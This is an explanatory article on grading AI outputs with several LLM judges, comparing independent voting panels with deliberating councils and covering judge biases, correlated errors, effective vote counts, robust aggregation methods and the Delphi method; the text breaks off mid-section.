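# Deliberating councils and independent panels of AI judges

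## What it means to grade AI outputs with several judges

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades output, usually from another language model. Developers use them to compare models, pick training examples and supply the reward when they train a model further. Human graders are too slow and expensive for many thousands of answers. Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, are poor at measuring the quality of free-form writing.

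A single AI judge makes mistakes, some of them predictable, so evaluators often have several judges grade the same output. In an independent panel, the judges vote separately, and a fixed rule such as a majority combines their votes. In a deliberating council, the judges read one another's reasons and may change their verdicts before the votes are counted. Researchers disagree about whether reading the other judges' reasons helps.

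### What a judge returns

*LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), treats a judge as a function. It takes the kind of grading wanted, the criteria, the item to grade and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a verdict, the reasons for it and suggestions for improvement. The verdict can be a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two outputs. A panel normally uses only the verdict, while a council also needs the reasons.

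An invented example shows both common ways of grading. A user asks for a short program that returns the largest number in a list. Answer A is three bare lines of correct code. Answer B includes comments, a paragraph of explanation and a sample run, but its code has a bug. It starts with zero as the largest number so far and replaces it only when it finds a larger one. Given a list of −3 and −5, it returns 0, which is not in the list.

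The judge can score each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. For example, it might score correctness, completeness and clarity from 0 to 5 and average the three. A judge that spots the bug in B might give it 0, 4 and 5, an average of 3.0, and give A 5, 3 and 3, an average of 3.67. A judge that misses the bug might give B full marks. Real rubrics look much like this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had judges score medical answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Other rubrics break the task into yes-or-no items, such as "returns the right number when every entry is negative".

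The judge can also compare the answers directly. It reads A and B in one prompt and names the better one. Some setups also let it declare a tie.

The grading format limits what a judge can express. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) had three judges grade the same 15,406 responses in five formats. When the judges could only accept or reject, two or more responses tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts. A scale from 0 to 100 separated the responses better, but the judges mostly gave multiples of five, and the scale was equivalent to one with only 7 to 12 equally used levels.

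### How researchers check a judge, and where judges go wrong

To test a judge, researchers need a reference label, an answer they treat as correct. This is easy for the two programs, because anyone can run both on a few lists, including some with negative numbers, and record that A passes and B fails. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses labels of this kind, taken from unit tests and from instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas".

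Open-ended questions have no such test, and their labels usually come from people, who also disagree. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used 80 questions labelled by the majority view of three annotators, and each annotator alone matched that label only 69% to 76% of the time. A judge that departs from such a label has not necessarily made a mistake. For a medical benchmark without ground truth, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the reference. This is workable, but an error that most of the five share counts as the right answer.

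The simplest measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the labels. Many papers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. It is defined as $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A judge that matches 80% of the labels on evenly split two-way choices, where chance gives 50%, has a kappa of 0.6.

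Checks of this kind, and simpler ones that need no labels, have turned up three well-known biases.

- **Position.** A judge may favor an answer for its place in the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, showed four judges the same pairs of summaries in both orders and allowed no ties; depending on the judge and the prompt layout, 24% to 53% of the verdicts flipped.
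- **Length.** Longer answers tend to win. In the same study the longer summary took 74% of decided pairs, and 57% once the researchers had held all summaries to a common length budget.
- **Preference for one's own outputs.** Ansari and colleagues had eight models rank all eight models' answers to 620 clinicians' questions. Every model placed its own answer higher than the other judges placed that same answer, by 1.22 places on average.

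These biases vary with the judge and the test setup. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers, allowed ties, and found almost no position bias. Other tests forced the judge to pick a winner, which probably explains much of the higher bias they found. Zarei and colleagues cut disagreement between the two answer orders by 44–65% when they allowed ties and made the judge reflect on each criterion first. On length, three of Soumik's judges favored padded answers, one was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the shorter version.

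If a judge's verdict changes when the two outputs are shown in the opposite order, the verdict may be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four judges matched the reference label on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the swap. Where the verdict changed, they matched it on 47–51% of the pairs, about the same as random guessing.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs, is the bias that most directly suggests using more than one judge. It persists even when the grading criteria are objective. In the worst case that Pombal and colleagues measured, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly judge that its own code passed a test as to make the same mistake about code from unrelated models. In their instruction-following tests, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

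### The independent panel and the deliberating council

In an independent panel, each judge grades the output without seeing any other judge's verdict or reasons, and a rule fixed in advance combines the verdicts into one. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) defines the final score as $f(\{J(a) : J \in P\})$, where $a$ is the output, $P$ is the panel, $J(a)$ is the verdict of judge $J$, and $f$ is the voting function, such as a majority or an average.

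Suppose three judges grade the two programs. The first two miss the bug and give B 5.0; the third finds it and gives B 3.0. All three give A 3.67. B wins on average score, 4.33 to 3.67, and if the judges vote instead, B wins two to one. The third judge noted that B returns 0 for −3 and −5, but no other judge reads the note.

A deliberating council adds at least one round, in which every judge reads what the others wrote and responds. Each judge may then keep or revise its verdict before the fixed rule combines the verdicts. In the example, the first two judges see the third judge's objection. They can check it by tracing the program through a list of two numbers, and if they do, A wins three to nothing. The discussion can also favor B. If two judges praise B's clear documentation and the third concedes that lists of negative numbers are rare, B wins unanimously. That is worse than the panel's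 two-to-one result, which at least showed that one judge disagreed.

A council does not have to reach agreement. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran councils with and without a consensus requirement. Both councils and panels can be diverse (made up of different models) or homogeneous (made up of copies of one model).

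Many councils begin as panels. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), for example, the jurors first judge separately and then deliberate with a moderator. This order lets experimenters combine the judges' verdicts once before the discussion and again after it, then compare the results to see what the discussion changed. When judges speak in turn from the start, only the first gives a verdict uninfluenced by the others.

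### Debate, chairs and repeated sampling

People most easily confuse councils with debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In a debate, two debaters defend the opposite sides they were given, whatever the evidence, and only the judge decides between them. Council members each report their own verdict and may change it.

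The experiment by Carro and colleagues had two stages. In the first, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known technology and another copy argued for a false one, with three turns each. The judges, who were people in some runs and weaker models in others, read the exchange and gave their verdicts. In the second, collective stage, the judges discussed freely, discussed until they agreed, or had their votes counted without discussion.

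Many papers also call deliberation "debate". The subtitle of *ChatEval* uses the term "multi-agent debate", though its judges have no sides to defend. Conversely, *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) lists CourtEval among multi-judge frameworks. In CourtEval, a grader gives a first score, a critic attacks it, a defender answers the critic, and the grader revises the score. CourtEval is closer to debate before a judge, because only one of the three models returns a verdict.

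A chair, or "meta-judge", is a model that reads the judges' verdicts and decides alone. In a system called PRE, several reviewers grade separately and a chair model aggregates their evaluations. A chair that read the three reports on the two programs might notice the note about negative numbers and overrule the majority, which no vote-counting rule could do. But only the chair sees the judges' reasons, so the judges can't respond or reconsider, and the chair's biases directly affect the result. Some designs add discussion. In MAJ-EVAL, which Yu also describes, agents discuss in groups and an aggregator agent then turns their feedback into final scores.

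Repeated sampling means asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common reply. Soumik tested a version with three calls at different settings of the model's randomness. Repeated sampling reduces chance variation in a judge's replies, but it cannot supply knowledge or attention that the model lacks. If a model overlooks the bug in program B nine times out of ten, the majority of three independent calls overlooks it about 97% of the time. A panel of different models has a better chance of including one that notices the bug, but different models also share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

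### ChatEval, PoLL and the word "council"

ChatEval, by Chan and colleagues, was the first of the two early designs that later papers most often cite as models, and the one in which judges discuss the answers. It gave copies of a single GPT model different personas and had them comment on a pair of answers over a set number of turns, with each copy reading what the others had said. It then decided comparisons by majority vote and averaged the scores, without requiring a consensus. When every copy got the same persona, the advantage over a single judge disappeared.

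The paper prints one such discussion, about two lists of tips for dealing with stress. The first judge, Alice, prefers the second list for its extra detail. Bob agrees but points out that the first list is more concise, and asks whether the extra detail makes the second more helpful. Carol finds them equally valuable. Alice keeps her view for another turn, and the final verdict is a tie, as it was among the human annotators. The designers picked this single case, and the transcript alone doesn't show whether Bob's point corrected a bias toward length or the judges simply compromised.

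Verga and colleagues introduced PoLL, the Panel of LLM Evaluators, in 2024 to save money and reduce the effect of each model's preference for outputs from its own family. Three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) grade each output separately, without discussion. The panel decides whether an answer is correct by majority vote, but it averages scores from 1 to 5 because three judges often produce no majority among five options. It agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost.

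A system's name doesn't show whether its judges deliberate or grade independently. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 models write 100 interpersonal dilemmas, answer them all and grade one another's answers. Each judge compared every answer with one fixed reference model's answer, in both orders. The researchers then combined the judgments by majority, by mean or by counting every judgment equally. No judge read another's reasons, so this "council" is a large independent panel.

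The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a small web application called llm-council in November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces his description, in which the models "review and rank each other's work" before a "Chairman LLM" writes the reply. According to VentureBeat, the reviewing models see the answers without names attached, and the chair receives the user's question, the answers and the rankings. The models read one another's answers, but they do not then read one another's reviews and revise their rankings. The chair also produces a reply to the user rather than a verdict on an existing answer.

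In a deliberating council, each judge reads the others' reasons before its own verdict is final. In the example of the two programs, this could lead the two mistaken judges to correct their verdicts, or lead the third to drop a sound objection. Neither can happen on an independent panel, because its judges don't see each other's reasons. When does seeing other judges' reasons make the final verdict more accurate?

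## Why independent votes add less than they seem to

How much judges could gain from discussion depends on how well they do without it. The usual argument for an independent panel is that different judges make different mistakes, so a majority vote cancels most of them out. This argument rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that each judge is right more often than not and that the judges' errors are independent. LLM judges don't meet the second assumption.

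### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than chance and that voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake on a question doesn't make another voter more likely to get it wrong. If both assumptions hold, the majority's accuracy on a two-way question approaches 100% as the panel grows.

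If each of $k$ judges is right with probability $p$, and $k$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{m=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{k-m}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $m$ judges are right. If nine judges are each right 68% of the time, the chance that exactly five are right is 19%, and for six, seven, eight and nine it is 27%, 25%, 13% and 3%. These add up to a chance of about 87% that the majority is right. A majority of three such judges would be right 76% of the time, and a majority of 25 would be right 97% of the time.

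When judges are each right less than half the time on a two-way question, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. With nine independent judges who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

Independence is harder to check. Suppose judges pass or fail programs, and each judge is right 80% of the time on 80% of the programs. The other 20% contain a trap, and there each judge is right only 20% of the time. A judge's overall accuracy is again 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Nine of these judges, voting separately, produce a correct majority on 98% of the ordinary programs and 2% of the traps, so the panel is right 79% of the time overall, instead of the 87% expected if the judges' errors were independent. Adding judges could never raise the panel's accuracy above 80%, because a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict on a trap.

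Judges can work in isolation and still be wrong on the same items. The judges on an "independent panel" vote separately, but the theorem requires their errors to be statistically independent.

### Nine judges from seven model families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple tested the independence premise on nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main task was natural language inference. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, it picks the likelier of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer was the reference label. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among those with high, moderate and low agreement between people. On MNLI the nine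 judges averaged about 68% accuracy, the figure used in the worked example above.

The error correlation between two judges, $\phi$, is calculated by scoring each judge 1 on every item it gets wrong and 0 on every item it gets right, then correlating the two sets of scores. It is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. Two independent judges who are each wrong 32% of the time would both be wrong on about 10% of items. Kohli found a mean $\phi$ of 0.391 across the 36 pairs of judges on MNLI. With that correlation, the same two judges would both be wrong on about 19% of items.

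The effective number of votes follows from $\phi$ in a few steps. If each judge's error has variance $v$, the average error of $k$ judges has variance

$$\frac{v}{k}\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\phi\bigr)$$

The average of $n$ fully independent judges would have variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish used in survey sampling:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.13} = 2.18$$

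As $k$ grows, the number of effective votes approaches $1/\phi$, here about 2.6. No panel with this average correlation can exceed that number, however many judges it has. Five of the nine judges supply 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four add 0.22. In the invented example with the traps, $\phi$ is 0.26, and nine judges supply 2.9 effective votes.

This number describes the variance of an average and does not directly give the accuracy of a majority, so Kohli also simulated how the panel would have scored if its judges' errors were independent. The simulation kept each judge's pattern of mistakes, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, but drew each vote independently. On MNLI, it predicted 94% accuracy. This is higher than 87% mainly because MNLI has three labels. Judges who err can split between two wrong answers, so the right one can win with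 only four votes. The real panel scored 72.0%, 22 percentage points lower than the simulation predicted.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when unanimous.

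Some of these errors are open to dispute. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third on which people disagreed most, and on 22 the reference label had less than half of the human votes. But ambiguity does not explain the whole effect, since the nine judges still supplied only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. In Kohli's simulation, shared difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall with three levels of difficulty and 13.5% with ten. Those levels were based on human disagreement, though, and an item that people find easy can still mislead every model, like the traps in the example.

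Natural language inference is a classification task, but judges are mostly used for grading. Kohli therefore repeated the test on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is known, and found the same pattern.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
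| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the randomness of the replies, but the effective number of votes on MNLI stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, that number fell to 1.94 and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

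### More models, and more accurate ones

Choosing judges from different companies does little to reduce correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different ones. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the full nine-judge panel was worth.

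Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found shared errors on a much larger scale. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face data the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

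This differs from $\phi$, which measures whether two judges fail on the same items. Both affect a vote with more than two options. A correct minority can still win if the other judges split among several wrong answers, but it usually loses if they choose the same one.

Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Switching to more accurate judges, as developers will want to do, is therefore unlikely to restore independence. Shared errors also distort grades when judges resemble the model they are grading. In the same study, judges that marked other models' answers against their own overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

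A much larger panel is subject to the same limit. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models on 1,000 items from each of Kohli's three inference datasets. By the same formula, the 32 judges were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 independent votes.

They then measured how closely the panel's spread of votes matched the spread among the 100 annotators, rather than whether the panel found the most common human answer. By that measure, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn people, and they projected that doubling it to 64 judges would add at most 0.12. The effective number of votes therefore depends somewhat on what the votes are for, but it did not come close to 32 on either measure.

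Li and colleagues improved panels of the five or seven most accurate judges by replacing one or two of them with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strongest judges largely duplicated one another. The researchers chose and compared the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items could be smaller.

### "They are one opinion repeated"

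A critic could use these figures to argue against any scheme with several judges, with or without discussion. If the models have learned from much the same text and make the same mistakes, agreement among nine judges is no stronger evidence than one judge's verdict.

This overstates the evidence if taken literally. If the judges' errors were identical, the panel would score the same as its average member. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% and their majority scored 72.0%, so voting removed some errors. The objection fits a homogeneous panel better. In ChatEval, copies of one model with the same persona did no better than a single judge.

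It also explains why earlier results looked more encouraging. PoLL, the three-model panel of Verga and colleagues, outperformed a single large judge. Kohli attributes this to PoLL's designers comparing panels with the average individual judge, which a panel beats easily because its members' peculiarities partly cancel. Both findings can be true, since a panel can improve on a typical judge and still do worse than the best one.

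### "Use the best judge alone"

That suggests a simpler policy of using only the best judge, and Kohli's table supports it. The best single judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 points on SNLI, 2.5 on AlphaNLI and 2.8 on RewardBench. On MNLI the panel was ahead by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. Removing any one of six judges from the MNLI panel would have raised its accuracy. A weaker judge whose errors overlap with the others' adds votes for the same wrong answers, and those votes can overrule a better judge.

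It is hard to know which judge is best, because the answer depends on the task. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI and RewardBench. A developer who picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its SNLI score and used it alone on MNLI would have got 68.3%, below the panel's 72.0%. Comparing judges requires many reference labels from the task at hand. With 100 labelled items, a measured accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which is larger than the 3.5-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B on MNLI.

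Published comparisons also overstate the best judge's lead a little. Researchers usually pick the best judge using the same items on which they then compare it with the panel, so part of its lead may be luck. Even if a single judge is more accurate than the panel, it may be grading its own output, which judges tend to favor, and there are no other votes whose disagreement could signal a doubtful verdict.

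This objection still matters for a developer who has several hundred labels and a stable task. If one judge is clearly more accurate than the others, adding weaker judges that make similar errors is likely to lower accuracy and will certainly cost more. The case for a panel is strongest when labels are scarce, the task keeps changing, or the best judge is also one of the models being judged.

### What better aggregation can fix

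A majority vote or an average gives every judge equal weight. Two methods from 2026 are designed to protect the result from a bad judge without anyone identifying that judge beforehand.

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) deals with judges that fail outright. A judge may give almost everything top marks, or return a reply that the software cannot read and records as zeros. In the paper's data, one small judge returned unreadable replies to a third of the prompts in a multilingual set. Such failures distort the panel's average. If two judges give an answer 4 and the software records 0 for the third, the mean is 2.7.

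RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point whose total distance from the judges' scores is smallest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert y_i - z \rVert$$

Here $y_i$ is the list of judge $i$'s scores on all the criteria. On a single scale this is the ordinary median, so the result in the example is 4. With several criteria it also gives less weight to a judge whose combination of scores is odd, even if each score looks plausible on its own.

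The researchers tested the geometric median by injecting faults into real judges' scores. In one test they corrupted 30% of the scores from a three-judge panel, setting each criterion at random to the top or bottom of its scale. The geometric median's typical error was about 19% smaller than the mean's. When the false scores lay far outside the scale, its error was hundreds of times smaller, although a simple range check would catch most of those scores. With no injected faults, the geometric median was slightly worse than the mean, by at most 6.4%.

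This protection works while the faulty judges are in the minority. If two of three judges share a bias, the geometric median falls near their scores, and correlations measured by Acharya and colleagues suggest that this will be common. Their judges' scores correlated at 0.49 to 0.71, which by the $1/\phi$ formula would cap a panel at between 1.4 and 2 effective votes. Scores also correlate when both judges are right, so that range probably overstates shared error. But the researchers also measured the correlation between judges in whether they came close to the reference label on the same items. It was 0.45 to 0.53, which made three judges worth about 1.5 effective votes.

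BT-σ, by Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, handles judges that are merely less reliable than others. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise preferences into a ranking. The model gives each item $i$ a quality $s_i$ and makes the probability that it beats item $j$ depend on the difference in quality. BT-σ divides that difference by a number $\sigma_k$ for each judge:

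$$P_k(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

The method estimates all the qualities and $\sigma_k$ together from the judges' preferences alone, without human labels. A judge whose preferences fit one consistent ranking gets a small $\sigma_k$ and more influence, while a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A gets a large $\sigma_k$.

Qian and colleagues tested BT-σ with eight small open models. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, the panel's ranking had a correlation of 50.5 with the human ranking, where 100 is perfect. Plain averaging reached 45.2. Most of that gain came from the Bradley–Terry model itself, which reached 49.4 with equal weights. The best single judge scored 50.4. On Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue replies, BT-σ scored 59.9 and averaging scored 54.6, but the best single judge reached 63.7.

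Consistency is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent even when the shorter one is better. The researchers acknowledge that if most judges share such a preference, the method cannot distinguish them from a majority that is right.

Neither paper reports how much of the shortfall from independent voting its method recovers, but Kohli calculated this for older methods. One, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error pattern from how the judges agree and disagree. Another weights judges by their accuracy, estimated from reference labels. The best result from these two was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 11% of the gap. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority vote, probably because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy and these judges often agreed on a wrong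 answer. A third method, which chose weights to offset the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

Better aggregation therefore helps with a broken or erratic judge, but it can do little about errors that most of the panel shares. Other voting rules, such as a minority veto, change which mistakes get through but still use the same correlated verdicts.

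### The limits of a three-judge median

Newer judges show the same pattern on ordinary grading work. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) grade nine sets of essays, dialogues and answers against rubrics. Human grades served as the reference labels. They combined the three models' verdicts by taking the median, or the majority on yes-or-no criteria.

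They compared the median with the most accurate of four single judges: the three LLMs and Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no text. The median tied the best single judge on one set and trailed it on the other eight, by up to 12.8 points, though the difference was statistically clear on only three. Here too, the researchers chose the best judge by its accuracy on the test items themselves, which favors that judge.

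The largest loss was on essays by learners of English. Gemini's grade matched the human one about 30% of the time, while the other two LLMs' grades matched it 14% and 15% of the time. All three graded too harshly. The median of three scores is the middle one, so Gemini's milder grade could be the median only if another judge gave the same grade, and the median matched the human grade 17% of the time.

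Rao and Callison-Burch had expected Jev to make different errors from the LLM judges, since it works so differently from an LLM that reasons before it answers. But on 84 grades where Jev was confident and wrong, the three LLM judges repeated its wrong grade in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Adding Jev to the panel as a fourth judge never helped significantly. The human raters had disagreed with each other on most of the items behind these 84 errors, so some of the repeats may reflect a doubtful label.

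Still, at least one of the four judges often gave the right grade. On one set of long answers to everyday questions, at least one matched the human grade 82% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the best judge alone. Taking the median doesn't identify which judge is right on a given item.

### Why weak voting is not yet a case for deliberation

The fact that votes add so little doesn't mean that the judges should talk to one another. In Kohli's counts for MNLI, the majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items. On 51 of these, no judge had the right label, so a discussion would have had to produce an answer that none of the judges started with. On the other 229, at least one judge was right but was outvoted, and discussion would have corrected the verdict only if that judge could have persuaded the others.

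But on 430 items the majority was right and at least one judge was wrong, so a persuasive mistake could have turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A low effective number of votes does not show whether persuasion toward the right answer or toward the wrong one would be more common.

Deliberation reduces independence further. Acharya and colleagues note that methods in which judges interact create dependence by design, in exchange for whatever errors the interaction removes. If every discussion ends in full agreement, the judges' errors coincide completely, and by Kish's formula the council has one effective vote. The count is the same for a council whose discussions reach the right answer in all but one case and for a council that is usually wrong because it follows its most confident member, so a researcher needs reference labels to tell them apart.

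## How a council deliberates, step by step

A deliberating council usually works in five steps. Each judge privately writes a first verdict and its reasons. The judges exchange what they wrote, and each one keeps or revises its verdict. A stopping rule determines when the exchange ends, and another rule combines the final verdicts into one. Designers' choices at each step can change the outcome even when the judges stay the same.

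In an invented example, a user asks which years from 1896 to 1912 were leap years, and a model answers 1896, 1900, 1904, 1908 and 1912. Under the rubric, the answer passes only if the list is exactly right. The list is wrong because it includes 1900, and a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Three judges grade the answer, and in each round all three write at the same time.

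| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | Pass. The years rise in fours and none is missing. | Pass. All five years divide by 4. | Fail. 1900 divides by 100 but not by 400. |
| After round 1 | Fail. 1900 ÷ 400 is 4.75, so C's objection holds. | Pass. 2000 was a leap year, so century years can count. | Fail. Dividing by 4 is not enough for a century year. |
| After round 2 | Fail. 2000 divides by 400 and 1900 does not. | Fail. The year 2000 fits C's rule after all. | Fail. B's example is the case that the rule allows. |

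A majority vote on the first verdicts passes the answer two to one. After round 1 the majority fails it two to one, and after round 2 the vote is unanimous. Some papers call the private verdict round 0 or round 1, but here a round always means an exchange.

### Why the first verdict comes before any exchange

Once a judge has read another judge's verdict, there is no way to find out what it would have concluded alone. If B had seen A's pass before grading, nobody could tell from the record whether B's own pass was a second check or a copy of A's.

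The private first verdicts also give the developer an independent panel's result as a baseline. The correction rate is the share of wrong first verdicts that become right, and the loss rate is the share of right first verdicts that become wrong. In the example, both wrong verdicts became right and the one right verdict stayed right, so the correction rate is 100% and the loss rate is zero.

Many councils skip the discussion when the first verdicts agree. This saves work on easy items but lets through any error that all the judges share.

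The reasons need to be specific enough for another judge to check. In *Reasoning Jury*, where jurors look for mistakes in long chains of reasoning, each juror must name the faulty step, quote it and rate how serious the fault is. They must also rewrite any criticism that would fit a different problem equally well. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a similar requirement for a council that graded oral exams at New York University. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each read the transcript of a student's exam, gave 0 to 4 points on each of five criteria, and had to support every score with the student's own words.

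### The Delphi method

Anonymous written rounds are much older than language models. In 1953, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced repeated rounds with controlled feedback at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, to improve on how expert committees reach estimates. The procedure became known as Delphi.

*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) describes three features of the method. Participants answer privately and anonymously, because a committee tends to follow whoever talks most, and how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. The organisers control the feedback, usually by sending everyone a summary of the last round, which keeps out irrelevant talk. The group's answer is a statistic, such as the median of the final estimates, so participants don't have to agree, which reduces the pressure to conform. In a typical exercise, people whose estimates lie far from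 the median explain why. The organisers pass on the explanations, collect counterarguments and ask for new estimates.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested the procedure on students with questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Between the first and second estimates, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved away on 51 and did not change on 80. The students moved toward the median much more strongly than toward the true answer, so their agreement grew faster than their accuracy.

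In another RAND test, 11 people answered the same 20 questions twice without any feedback, and their second answers were as accurate as those of a group that had received feedback. Dalkey concluded that much of the benefit in that exercise came from thinking about the questions a second time. An experiment on councils should therefore include judges who reconsider the item without seeing what the others wrote, so that gains from a second look aren't attributed to discussion.

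In the other test, Dalkey had participants with outlying estimates write down their reasons, and gave a summary to the whole group. The reasons did not make the estimates more accurate. This may not carry over to grading, where judges can check some of each other's reasons. Judge A can do so by dividing 1900 by 400, while a student can hardly verify a stranger's reason for a guess about telephones in Africa.

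In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974), himself at RAND, called the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and advised against using it until experiments had established its principles. Researchers have nevertheless adapted its format for language models. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models with different personas estimate a quantity, such as a risk. Between rounds, another model acts as mediator and sends the panel summary statistics and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without saying who made them.

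### Verdicts, reasons or both

The judges in a council could share only their verdicts. This takes little compute and shows a lone dissenter that the others disagree. But if A and B receive only the word "fail" from C, they have no indication of where to look for the mistake. Each judge can act only on the count of verdicts, which encourages conformity.

Sharing the reasons without the verdicts is meant to make judges weigh the arguments instead of counting votes. But the verdict is hard to hide. If one judge writes that 1900 isn't divisible by 400, the others can tell that its verdict was to fail an answer calling 1900 a leap year.

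Most councils share both, either in full or as a digest. A digest keeps the prompts short but may leave out the most important objection. Ipeirotis and Rizakos gave each grader the other two graders' complete scores, justifications and quotations. In one exam, a grader lowered the student's problem-framing score to 3 after a peer noted that the student had never worked through the project's second-order effects. The grader justified the change by citing the transcript, not the peer's score.

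### Showing or hiding who wrote what

The New York graders were identified to one another only as "Peer 1" and "Peer 2", so that no grader could defer to a famous model's name. A judge in such a council can still identify its own text.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed that information too. Their agents answered questions and did not grade, but the exchange worked as it does in a council. Five copies of one model each answered a question, then saw their own answer next to one peer's answer and answered again. For the cases where those two answers differed, the researchers calculated

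$$\Delta = P(\text{takes the peer's answer}) - P(\text{repeats its own answer})$$

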